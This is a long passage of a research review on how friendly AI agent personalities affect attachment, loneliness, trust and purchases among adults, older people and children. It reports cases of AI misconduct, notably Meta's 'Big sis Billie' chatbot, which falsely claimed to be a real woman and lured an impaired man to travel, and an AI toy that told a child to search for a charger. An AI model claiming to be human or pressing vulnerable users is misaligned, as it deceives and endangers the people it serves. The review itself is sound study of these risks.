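The friendly versions were more engaging but no more helpful, and much of their appeal wore off. In the first session, participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the reserved versions. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the reserved versions rose by 0.19:

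11 − 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 4

Slightly more than half of the change came from people warming to the reserved agent, and the rest from people tiring of the friendly one. A company that uses one-off tests to choose its agent's manner will overestimate how much regular customers prefer the friendly version.

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly through separation distress, asking participants to rate how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all versions of the agent, and somewhat faster with the friendlier ones, even though participants came to enjoy the friendly agent less. Participants' sense that the agent understood them declined over the same period.

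This is weaker evidence of craving than the word "wanting" suggests. People can be sad that something is ending without feeling driven to go back to it, and most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the agent. Some may also have been sorry to finish a pleasant, paid routine. That could explain a rise in every group, but not why distress was 6 points higher with the friendly versions, since all participants had the same pay and timetable. The higher intention to seek AI companionship is closer to wanting in the ordinary sense, but participants may never act on it.

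Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the agent or leave immediately for the same pay. About 44% stayed to say goodbye. This rate did not differ significantly on average between the friendly and reserved versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the most reserved one. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, which suggests more than ordinary politeness. However, participants were not randomly assigned to the month-long or single-session trial.

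To look at individuals, the researchers sorted participants by whether their liking and their wanting had risen or fallen over the month. About 23% wanted the agent more while liking it less, a pattern they call "decoupled dependency". They estimate that one additional person shows it for every 23 who get a friendly version instead of a reserved one. This figure, the "number needed to harm", is one divided by the difference in risk:

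1 / 23 ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points

The friendly manner raised the share of people with this pattern from roughly 21% to 25%, so most of them would probably have shown it with a reserved agent too. Combining friendliness with emotional topics had a larger effect, with one additional case for every 11 people. But the classification depends only on the direction of each change, so someone who became slightly sadder and slightly more bored counts as a case. It does not establish dependence in the sense of use that a person struggles to reduce.

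Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek companionship peaked at a moderate dose of friendliness (+0.5) and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that excessive emotion or invented life experiences put people off. The median commercial model released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of about 0.28, so ordinary models were already fairly close to the level with the strongest effects.

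The topic of conversation sometimes mattered more than the agent's manner. Discussing emotional topics rather than policy raised reliance by 8.61 points, about three times the effect of friendliness, and raised the intention to seek AI companionship by 7.50 points. Part of the difference in reliance may come from how it was measured. Participants were asked whether they had used the agent's information or acted on its advice, and a debate about government policy gives people little advice to act on.

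None of this made participants noticeably better or worse off. After a month, emotional health was the same in the friendly and reserved groups. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out even a small effect by the usual convention. Social health, a combined measure of loneliness and social connectedness, did not differ significantly either. People felt a little better right after talking to a friendly agent, but this benefit shrank over the month. Kirk and colleagues suggest that heavy use might crowd out healthier activities, but their measures of social life showed no sign of this after four weeks.

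Participants who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. A comparison with the single-session trial suggests that the policy group improved while the emotional group stayed the same. If so, the emotional conversations did no harm, but people might have benefited more from spending the time on something else.

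The trial provides little evidence about vulnerable groups. Kirk and colleagues recorded participants' ages and initial loneliness but present their main results as averages for the whole sample. A null average effect on wellbeing could hide harm or benefit to a small number of lonely people.

### Heavy use in the MIT and OpenAI trial

Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI ran another four-week trial, which Phang and colleagues report alongside their analysis of ChatGPT use. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice, and to have conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any topic the participant chose. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

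The result that attracted the most attention was that people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study, whichever version they had. The researchers did not assign how long people used it, so this does not show that longer use caused the difference. A lonely person has more reason to keep talking, and someone who is already becoming dependent will use the chatbot more almost by definition. People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more dependent on it, but this is also a correlation.

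In the trial, voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users, but this advantage faded among people who used the chatbot heavily, especially with the neutral voice. Participants chose how much to talk, so the heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. The trial therefore offers no firm evidence that a human-sounding voice, one of the strongest social signals, makes people more dependent.

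Non-personal conversation, the closest of the three types to an everyday transaction, was associated with greater dependence among heavy users. Personal conversation tended to be associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended conversation. This seems to conflict with Kirk and colleagues' finding that emotional topics increased reliance, but the two teams used different measures and comparison topics. The finding on non-personal topics applies only to people who chose to talk a lot, but it still gives companies a reason not to assume that an agent that avoids personal topics can never lead to dependence.

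Participants in the trial were on average less lonely at the end than at the beginning, but all of them used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether the chatbot was responsible.

### Do companions make people lonely, or do lonely people choose them?

If users of companion chatbots are lonelier than other people, the chatbots may have made them lonely, lonely people may have been more likely to start using them, or both. The distinction matters for policy because discouraging use would help if the chatbots cause loneliness, but could deprive people of comfort if they were already lonely when they started.

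Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey by Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues of 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service on which people design and talk to chatbot characters. Fewer than 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but slightly over half described a chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. Of those surveyed, 244 also donated their chat transcripts, and more than 80% of these chats revolved around emotional and social support. A company that asked customers why they use its agent could therefore miss much of what they get from it.

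At first, more intense use appeared to go with higher wellbeing. But among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, intense use went with lower wellbeing, most strongly when they used the chatbot for companionship. People who were more willing to tell the chatbot sensitive things also had lower wellbeing, although confiding in other people usually improves wellbeing.

The researchers suspect that a chatbot offers quick relief but not what people need in the long run, and that this may leave isolated users with even less human contact. This is plausible, but the survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show cause and effect. A divorce, for example, may lead someone to lose friends, feel worse, talk to a chatbot every night and tell it a great deal. The study identifies a group that deserves attention, but it does not establish the harm that the headline of Stanford HAI's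 article suggests.

Random assignment removes the problem of selection only if it applies to real use. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria. In one, 167 university students read about a conversation with a chatbot that used either empathetic language and emoticons or standard, robotic replies. Students in the empathetic group reported higher psychological wellbeing but lower social wellbeing, which covers integration into a community and the quality of face-to-face relationships. In another experiment, with 350 students, the effects were larger when students imagined the chatbot beside them in augmented reality, which places digital images in a view of the real room.

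No one in these experiments used a chatbot long enough for it to affect their friendships. The students answered questions right after reading a scenario or watching a demonstration, so the results show how they expected such a chatbot to affect them. Their predictions may be accurate, but Kirk and colleagues found no significant change in social health when people talked to a friendly agent for a month.

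Studies that follow people over time can show whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. 404 Media reports that the researchers questioned more than 2,000 people every three months. Those who increased their chatbot use tended to feel slightly more isolated later, and those who became more isolated tended to use chatbots slightly more later. The two associations were similar in size, which suggests that isolation partly drives chatbot use and chatbot use partly drives isolation. But a change that the researchers did not measure, such as a new job in another city, could still have led to both.

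In a two-week randomised trial, 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. There was no indication, however, that the chatbot made students lonelier.

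### Is it addiction?

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* reviews research on problematic AI use and notes that there is no official diagnosis of chatbot addiction. Researchers have instead borrowed criteria used for addiction to gambling, gaming and social media. These include salience (the activity dominates a person's life), tolerance (the person needs more of it for the same effect) and withdrawal (stopping causes distress).

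Some argue that chatbot use can already meet such criteria. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang et al., 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries and described three types: escapist roleplay, "pseudosocial" companionship and the "epistemic rabbit hole", in which the attraction is information. The last type is relevant to agents that handle practical tasks because it does not require friendship with the software. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) also applies the framework of behavioural addiction to chatbot use, but it is a viewpoint article that draws on early clinical observations.

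Supporters of the label can cite users' reactions to losing a companion. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some people grieve when a company updates a companion's personality. When Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users described grief, anger and distress, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares to withdrawal. Some products are also designed to encourage frequent use. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* mentions chatbots that unlock new abilities with more use, and others that appear to need a daily visit.

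Dolan describes a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues compared 12 studies of robots and chatbots with strict psychological definitions. They concluded that none of this evidence amounted to true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. People did form bonds that mattered to them, but the researchers who ran the studies had often measured companionship, or a sense that someone was there, and called it attachment. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not by itself a disorder. Use is problematic when people lose control of it, let it crowd out other priorities or continue despite real harm.

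Critics of the term "addiction" have the stronger case on current evidence. Grief after an update is consistent with addiction, but also with the loss of something a person valued, and people can grieve for a friend without being addicted to them. Reddit posts can show what self-described addicts experience, but not how common the problem is or whether a clinician would agree that they are addicted. Kirk and colleagues' dose results also fit poorly with addiction. They note that larger doses typically strengthen dependence in known addictions, but their most intense version produced less attachment than the moderate one.

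The review was not exhaustive, it covered work only up to 2025, and the records of its original database search had not survived. It concluded that chatbot addiction has not been proven, which does not rule out that some people suffer from it. Better questionnaires would help to settle the matter. PsyPost describes one that asks whether people have tried and failed to cut back, which is closer to dependence than how many hours they spend or how sad they feel when a study ends.

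A company or regulator does not need a diagnosis before it acts. If Daniel keeps putting off his sister to talk to an assistant and wishes he didn't, he is losing something valuable whether or not he has a disorder. But calling his habit an addiction could make him ashamed of something that is getting him through a bad year.

### From a month of conversation to a hotel booking

Kirk and colleagues' single-session trial is a better guide to most transactions than their month-long one, whose participants spent about two to three and a half hours with their agents on topics chosen to encourage discussion. A guest who changes a booking twice a year spends only a few minutes with a hotel's agent. The single-session trial found no lasting effects. A month later, people who had used a friendly version scored only 1.29 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship than those who had used a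 reserved one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups' emotional and social health did not differ either.

A friendly manner may still do harm in a short transaction. The friendly versions had their largest advantage in engagement at the first session, before attachment had time to form. If that appeal affects what people buy, a one-off customer may be more open to it than a regular one who is used to the agent. In the e-book experiments, one conversation was enough to change what people chose. For brief dealings, an unneeded £40 purchase is a more realistic worry than attachment, and studies of attachment would not detect it.

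Findings about companion apps are even harder to apply to hotels or banks, where customers did not choose the agent and often want to finish quickly. A lonely customer might still keep talking to a warm agent, but none of the studies of companion users tested that.

The month-long results are more relevant to agents that people use every day, such as those that give reminders or help with a household budget. The average increase in attachment includes the half of Kirk and colleagues' participants who discussed government policy rather than their private lives. But the researchers paid people to come back every weekday and talk for several minutes. Ten-second reminders may not have the same effect, even after a year, and no trial described here has tested them.

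Attachment seems most likely to grow out of a transaction when the agent is a general-purpose assistant, because the same agent can change a hotel booking in the afternoon and discuss a bereavement at night. Researchers who study only companion apps would miss users who become attached this way, and so would a hotel that looked only at its own bookings.

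## Older adults

To test whether a warm agent affects older customers more than younger ones, researchers have to compare it with a less warm agent in both age groups. Many studies of older people and conversational agents lack a younger group, a second style of agent, or both.

### A considerate or a curt reminder

Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, varied the agent's manner within one age group. In their study, 140 Americans with an average age of 66 followed illustrated stories about Arthur, an older man who lives alone with a voice assistant named Robin. Robin gave Arthur routine reminders and emergency alerts, and explained the reason for each. The researchers used the Trait Modulation Keys to make Robin high or low in agreeableness, or high or low in extraversion, and randomly assigned 35 people to each of the four versions. Robin's synthetic voice kept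 the same pitch and a neutral emotional setting, so only the wording differed.

In one story, Robin reminds Arthur to take out the trash, which he likes to do on Thursdays after breakfast. In the agreeable version, Robin explains, "Since it is Thursday morning, I thought a reminder now might be helpful." In the disagreeable version, Robin says, "It is Thursday morning, so take it out now."

Participants rated Robin and its explanations on seven scales. Mathur and colleagues report the difference between the agreeable and disagreeable groups as a rank-biserial correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when neither group tends to give higher ratings. If *r* is known, the chance that a randomly chosen person from the agreeable group gave a higher rating than one from the disagreeable group, counting a tie as half, is

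(1 + *r*) / 2

| Rating | *r* | Chance of a higher rating with agreeable Robin |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.378 | 69% |
| Likeability | 0.372 | 69% |
| Trust | 0.331 | 67% |
| Intention to adopt | 0.319 | 66% |
| Reliance | 0.311 | 66% |
| Satisfaction with explanations | 0.299 | 65% |
| Intelligence | 0.051 | 53% |

The first six differences were statistically significant, and the last was not. Participants trusted the agreeable Robin more but did not rate it significantly more intelligent, though over half of the answers on the intelligence scale were at the maximum, which left little room for a difference. High and low extraversion did not differ significantly on any of the seven ratings.

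The study compared a considerate assistant with a curt one and had no neutral version. People who heard the disagreeable Robin called it "rude", "condescending" and "nagging", so the gap may be due more to one assistant's rudeness than to the other's warmth. That would fit the experiments on adults in general, in which people trusted unpleasant agents less but trusted charming agents little more than polite ones.

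The reliance score comes from a questionnaire, and the reminders were addressed to a cartoon character, so no participant had to act on one. Participants had been active on an online research platform for at least a year, and 84% had more than a little experience with voice assistants. They may react quite differently from an 85-year-old who has never used one. The most important limitation is that the study had no younger group for comparison. A 30-year-old might dislike being ordered to take out the trash just as much, in which case age would make no difference.

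Robin justified each message by citing either something Arthur had said in the past or current sensor readings. In emergencies, participants trusted Robin more when it cited sensors, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. This is reasonable, since a live reading is better evidence of a fire than a remembered habit. In routine reminders, the source made no significant difference.

However, the benefit of sensor evidence depended on how lively Robin was. Averaged over both kinds of message, the evidence raised trust in the reserved Robin by 0.31 points but left trust in the extraverted Robin almost unchanged (−0.03). Mathur and colleagues suggest that concise wording may present the data as direct evidence. Exclamation marks and enthusiasm may also distract people from the evidence, which would be a problem if a lively agent had poor grounds for its advice. The experiment cannot separate these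 explanations, or show whether older people are more easily distracted than others.

### Comparing generations

*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) compared age groups in a sample of 1,485 Americans aged 18 to 77. Participants clicked to send 20 ready-made questions about cooking, careers, travel, health and medication. Everyone could read the answers, and about half also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". As far as the researchers knew, every answer was accurate.

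The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, scored 1.14 points below the overall average for anthropomorphism on a scale that combined five ratings, such as "machine-like" to "human-like". The oldest group, aged 58 to 77, scored 0.47 points above it. The youngest also found the system less trustworthy than average, but the oldest group's overall trust did not differ significantly from the average. The results therefore suggest wariness among younger people more than high trust among older people.

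Cohn and colleagues found that hearing the voice made the system seem more human-like and its answers seem more accurate, with no sign that either effect varied with age. The oldest and youngest groups' anthropomorphism scores were 1.61 points apart (0.47 + 1.14), and the voice raised both groups' scores by a similar amount, roughly half a point. Removing the voice would therefore lower both groups' scores but leave the gap between them.

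Of the studies of older people described here, this one most directly tests whether age increases susceptibility, and it found no evidence that it does. The result may not extend to personality, because a voice is a different cue from a warm or chatty manner. The only change in wording, from "the system" to "I", had no effect on anthropomorphism or trust at any age, perhaps because participants stopped paying attention to a phrase they saw 20 times. The study could also have missed a small difference between ages.

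A survey at one point in time cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of growing up in a particular period. Today's wary 20-year-olds may become more trusting as they age, or may still be wary at 75. If they stay wary, a rule based on how today's older customers respond will eventually be out of date.

The oldest group anthropomorphised the system more than average but rated its answers as less accurate than average, so people who see a system as human-like do not necessarily believe it. Their doubts were mistaken in this case because the answers were correct, but the same caution could protect them from a less reliable agent.

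Older participants were also more likely than younger ones to say they would check answers about health and medication elsewhere, and less likely to say so about cooking, careers and travel. This is sensible because a wrong dose is more dangerous than a bad recipe, but they could still miss a wrong fee or date on a hotel booking. Participants only reported what they would do, and some may not check answers in practice.

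Cohn and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that give some reason to think age matters. In one, people aged 65 to 80 were more accepting of a voice assistant that used informal language, while formality made no difference to people aged 50 to 64. This is closer to a test of personality, but an effect in one group and none in another does not establish that the groups differ. Researchers have to test that difference directly. If informality raised acceptance by 0.4 points in the older group and 0.3 in the younger one, only the first effect might be statistically significant, even though the two are nearly equal.

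In the other experiment, which used scenarios about self-driving cars, people aged 65 to 87 lowered their trust less after a technical failure than younger people did. If the same is true of conversational agents, an older guest might keep believing a hotel's agent after it had twice quoted the wrong fee. The guest's trust would then be poorly calibrated to the agent's reliability. Making the agent more accurate would solve that problem, but making it less friendly might not.

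### Company and loneliness

Agents that provide company may benefit lonely older people. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of robots, smart speakers, chatbots and on-screen characters used by older people without cognitive impairment. It combined ten studies to estimate the change in loneliness and nine to estimate the change in depression.

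| Outcome | Standardised improvement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.350 | 0.180 to 0.520 |
| Depression | 0.464 | 0.327 to 0.602 |

These figures are the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of people's changes. Cohen's *d* in a randomised experiment would compare people who had an agent with people who did not, but Satake and colleagues had too few good controlled trials for that. They measured only how participants changed between the start and end of each study.

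People can improve for reasons unrelated to the agent. Someone who joins a study in an especially lonely month will probably be less lonely later anyway (regression to the mean). Visits from friendly researchers may also help. The few controlled trials showed only small differences between groups.

Satake and colleagues rated only one of 17 studies as high quality, and in all of them, the people assessing the outcomes knew who had used the agent. Half of the groups that used an agent had 18 people or fewer. Depression improved by an average of 1.3 points on a 15-point questionnaire, less than the change of about two points needed to be reasonably sure that any one person has improved. Still, no study found that loneliness or depression got worse on average, which is mild evidence that such agents don't usually harm older users.

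The review provides little evidence about the effects of personality. Many of the devices also offered reminders, music, games or video calls, any of which might have helped. Only one study used a large language model, and it did not report the figures needed for the combined estimates. A study of smart speakers, however, had a suggestive result. People who were lonelier at the start more often greeted the device as they would a person, and those who did so tended to become less lonely. Perhaps treating the device socially made it better company, or the people who greeted it were already more sociable.

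Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) describes a study from Singapore that seems to point the other way. Yow Wei Quin and colleagues had 140 people aged 60 to 89 talk to Ami Chat, a chatbot with the cartoon image of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman, and then asked whether they would use such a chatbot in daily life. They published the study in *Innovation in Aging* as *Factors influencing older adults' intention to use social chatbots*.

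Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’* has a headline that goes further than the data. Participants used only one chatbot, Ami Chat, so they could not compare one that pretended to be human with one that did not. The article reports that people who saw Ami Chat as more human-like were less willing to use it, but only "once the closeness of the interaction was accounted for". Among people who felt equally close to the chatbot, those who found it more human-like tended to be less interested in using it. But people who feel close to a chatbot may also find it more human-like, so removing its human touches could reduce the closeness that made them want to use it.

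The Singapore study's strongest lesson may be that social qualities matter to older users. Confidence with technology, health and similar factors explained 26% of the variation in people's intention to use the chatbot. How human-like and genuine it seemed, and how much the exchange resembled talking to a friend, explained another 27%. The team's earlier pilot, *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* (Sou, Lau and colleagues, 2025), likewise found that the quality of the social interaction predicted intention to use among 32 people who had talked to Ami Chat for about 20 minutes. Both studies recorded first impressions, which may not last.

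Sellers can also use older adults' wish for company to promote products. On Chinese video platforms, some AI characters address older viewers as relatives and then recommend products. In *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, Zou and Huang (2026) showed six one-minute videos about an AI-generated father and son to 372 Chinese adults aged 65 or over. Each video told a family story and then promoted nail clippers or tea. Lonelier viewers had a stronger sense that the characters were present and more empathy for them. Viewers with more empathy were more inclined to buy, even though labels identified the videos as AI-generated.

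Loneliness could plausibly lead to spending in this way, but the study does not establish that it does. Everyone saw the same videos, so the study cannot show whether a plain advertisement would have sold less tea, and it included no younger viewers for comparison. Average scores for loneliness, empathy and intention to buy were all close to 4 out of 5, and people who tend to agree with any statement would score high on all three. The videos were also not interactive, unlike a shop's agent.

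### Fraud and false belief

Fraudsters can copy the friendly manner of real companies' agents to represent a business or person that does not exist. Peter Slattery, who leads a project at MIT that catalogues AI risks, told Think Global Health that people looking for customer service or technical support may fall prey to scammers, who use what victims tell a fake chatbot to make later messages more believable. He cited a 2022 scam that involved a DHL chatbot. A customer used to warm, chatty agents from real delivery companies has little reason to find a fake one odd.

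Americans aged 60 and over reported nearly $5 billion in fraud losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024, more than any younger age group. This total does not show that older people are easier to deceive, because the group spans more years than the younger ones and many of its members have lifetime savings. Among people who report fraud to the US Federal Trade Commission, those in their twenties are more likely than those in their seventies to say they lost money, but older victims typically lose more.

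Of the four components of vulnerability, the reports give clearer evidence of a larger loss among older adults than of a stronger response. The reports are imperfect evidence because some victims never report what happened, and younger people may be less likely to report a failed attempt. Neither agency's 2024 totals show how much of the money involved conversational agents, let alone agents with a particular personality.

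Some researchers think older people are easier to deceive. Natalie Ebner, who studies fraud against older people at the University of Florida, told Think Global Health that they have more "truth bias" than younger adults, meaning they are more inclined to assume that others are honest. Cohn and colleagues' oldest participants, however, were sceptical of correct answers, which seems inconsistent with a general readiness to believe. Both findings may be right, since a person can doubt a machine's facts and still trust the intentions of someone who seems kind.

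A victim can value a scammer's attention while knowing that the affection is not real. One anonymous victim of a romance scam told Think Global Health that the bot did not love the victim but texted every morning, whereas "my children won't even call me once a month." Marti DeLiema, a fraud researcher at the University of Minnesota, says it is nearly impossible to get victims to break off the relationship with the scammer. Proof that the messages come from software might change little for a victim like this one, and more contact with family could help more.

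The best-known case of someone believing a chatbot was human is that of Thongbue Wongbandue, which Reuters reported in August 2025. Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose mental abilities had declined after a stroke, had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona made by Meta rather than by a fraudster. The chat carried a label identifying it as AI, but the chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman and invited him to an address in New York. On his way to catch a train there, he fell and injured his head and neck, and he died three days later.

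This case shows that an agent's claim to be human can lead someone to act on it, with fatal results, even on a large company's own service and with a label on the screen. How often this happens is unknown, because nobody knows how many older people have had similar conversations without harm. It is also unclear how much was due to age and how much to the stroke, since many 76-year-olds would have realised they were talking to a chatbot, and some younger people with a brain injury would not.

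It is also unclear how much Billie's personality contributed. The flirtation presumably gave Wongbandue a reason to travel, but the false assurances and the address may have mattered more. A reserved chatbot claiming to be a long-lost cousin might also have persuaded him to go to the station. Banning agents from claiming to be human or proposing to meet users in person would address the most dangerous features of the case without requiring every agent to be cold.

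People of any age can mistake software for a person if a company hides that it is software. CNA's *'They did actually feel real'* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic uncovered a studio in China that ran more than 20 versions of a dating app for American users. Three in four profiles were AI, although the app was advertised as fully human.

### Frailty, caution and independence

Old age can bring several conditions that make a customer vulnerable in different ways. Isolation probably does the most to increase exposure to agents, because someone with few visitors has more time and reason to talk to one. According to Think Global Health, a third of older adults report loneliness and a quarter are socially isolated, so neither describes most older people. Poor health may also increase exposure. In the Singapore study, people who rated their health less positively were keener to use the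 chatbot, which suggests that its most frequent users could be those with the most difficulties.

Hearing loss can make a spoken price harder to understand, whatever the agent's personality. Mathur and colleagues slowed Robin's speech by 10% and displayed a transcript, because older people understand less as speech gets faster. If Margaret, the retired pension manager, were hard of hearing, a slower voice and a written summary of the price would help her more than a less friendly tone.

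Poor memory mainly makes it harder to recover from an unwanted purchase, and an automatic reminder before the cancellation deadline would help forgetful customers of any age. Dementia is more serious because it can affect a person's ability to consent to the purchase at all.

Experience can make older adults more cautious, as Margaret's does when an agent offers her insurance she doesn't need. Older people also say they do extra checking on medical questions, which suggests they are similarly cautious where they know the stakes.

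Agents can also help people remain independent. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From digital companionship to capability building*, argue that researchers have focused too much on whether AI keeps older people company and should ask what it enables them to do. Someone who finds menus confusing might manage her own bookings by asking an agent for what she wants. But Zhou and colleagues also warn of over-reliance, less human contact and weaker independent judgement. If an agent keeps track of every appointment, its user may stop keeping a diary and not know when her appointments are if the service fails. Their paper is theoretical, so it cannot show which outcome is more common.

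An assistant's considerate manner may matter for independence because a reminder can easily sound like a reprimand. One participant in Mathur and colleagues' experiment said that the agreeable Robin's phrasing did not make Arthur "feel less capable of managing things". People who feel belittled by an assistant may switch it off and lose its medication reminders.

Lack of confidence is another obstacle. *Acceptance of AI-based assistive technologies for autonomy support among older adults*, a review of earlier research, cites some studies in which acceptance of assistive robots rose with age, especially when people found the robots useful, and others in which participants thought they were too old to learn. A patient, friendly agent might persuade someone who feels too old to learn to try online banking for the first time, but it would then also be well placed to sell them an account they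 do not need.

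## Children and adolescents

An AI agent's friendly personality could affect young children and teenagers in quite different ways. Most older customers know what a sale is, even if they misjudge the agent making it, but a four-year-old may not, and may also think that a talking toy has feelings. A fourteen-year-old usually understands both sales and software but may still want an agent's approval.

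Many young people already use such agents. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots, new research shows* (2026) reports a survey by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's media, in which nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion. 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

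*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) cites an earlier survey in which about three-quarters of American 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion. The survey counted ChatGPT as one if a teenager used it to talk about their day, and such figures depend heavily on what counts as a companion. They measure exposure and do not show how an agent's manner affects users.

### Under five: a toy that talks back

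Researchers at the University of Cambridge published *AI in the Early Years* in 2026, the first report from a year-long project on toys that use generative AI to talk with children up to the age of five. They surveyed early-years staff and held focus groups and workshops with staff and 19 leaders of children's charities. They also filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio Interactive, and then interviewed each child and a parent (University of Cambridge, *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*). According to Sim's *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological Safety’ Concerns*, the children were three to five years old and Gabbo contained an OpenAI chatbot.

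Children hugged and kissed the talking toy Gabbo and told it they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. When a five-year-old said "I love you", Gabbo replied, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard him, told him not to worry because it was "a happy little bot", and changed the subject.

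The first reply abandoned the toy's character and used a sentence that a small child could not have understood. The second stayed in character, and its cheerfulness made a mishearing sound like a dismissal. A toy with a plainer manner could also have misheard the boy, but if it had said "I didn't catch that", he might have repeated himself.

Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, worries that children may tell a toy about their feelings instead of telling an adult, and then get no comfort from either. She accepts that the hugs and declarations of love may simply reflect vivid imaginations. Brookings points out that children have formed one-sided bonds with stuffed animals and media characters for decades.

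Unlike a teddy bear, a talking toy can ask a child to do things. Brookings describes a family whose AI toy ran out of battery and told a five-year-old to find a charger. He began searching the house, and the toy did not suggest asking an adult. This is one family's experience, but it shows how readily a young child may act on an agent's request. He might also try to buy something if the toy told him to.

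Gabbo, an AI toy, was also bad at pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it could not open the present and moved on. When another child told it that it was time to sleep, it said that it did not sleep (Spichak, 2026, *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*). Both answers were accurate but spoiled the games. Designers who want a toy to be honest about being a machine have to decide when that honesty helps a child and when it only disrupts play.

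In Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns*, Jenny Gibson, the study's other co-author, suggests a compromise for when a child tells a toy they love it. The toy should not claim to love the child back, but it could call the remark sweet, explain that it is a toy without feelings like the child's, and offer a hug. She adds that researchers would need to test such a reply with families. A three-year-old may well ignore the explanation about feelings and remember the hug instead.

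Most of the parents and educators thought AI toys could help children develop communication skills. The paper *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?* reports that early-years staff saw a possible role for the toys in language and communication but thought it inappropriate for a toy to act as a friend. These are opinions about what the toys might do, and a filmed play session cannot show whether a child's language improves.

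The Cambridge team chose a small sample so they could watch each child closely. Their observations show what can go wrong, but not how often it does or whether it has lasting effects. All the children played with the same toy, so the study also cannot show whether a less affectionate personality would have suited them better. The team found only seven previous studies, all published between 2019 and 2022, before toys built on large language models became common. An estimated 22 million AI toys were sold worldwide in 2025, according to Spichak.

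The report recommends limiting how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them. Nobody has shown that such encouragement harms development, but the precaution is sensible because a toy can tell stories and play word games without telling a child that it is her best friend.

### School age: knowing it is a machine and treating it as a friend

Older children still treat chatbots socially, even though they know more about computers. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies of people under 18 who used chatbots built on large language models. The studies were published between 2022 and August 2025, and most concerned education.

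Jayathilake and Ma looked for features that led children to see a chatbot as human-like. They identified a human-like persona, such as a name, backstory or voice, in 19 studies, supportive companionship in 16, and help that adapted to the child in 14. These three features fit Epley and colleagues' account of anthropomorphism, but in 10 studies children also humanised characters that did not look human, including an emu, a tree and a lagoon.

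Jayathilake and Ma conclude that conversation alone may be enough to make a chatbot seem human-like to children, so giving it a robot's face may not prevent this. That is plausible, but some of the non-human characters also had voices or cartoon faces. To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers would have to compare characters that differed in only one of these features.

Eight of the studies reported what Jayathilake and Ma call "dual consciousness". A child may explain that a chatbot is "programmed by humans" and then ask whether it feels happy. There are at least three ways this could happen:

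- **Pretence.** The child knows the chatbot has no feelings but enjoys acting as if it did, as with a doll. Jayathilake and Ma favour this explanation and describe it as a willing suspension of disbelief.
- **Habit.** The child responds to friendly language as people usually do, without considering what produced it. Nass proposed this explanation for adults' politeness to computers.
- **A category in between.** Some children in the studies described chatbots as made by people but able to think for themselves. A child who believes this isn't pretending and sees no contradiction.

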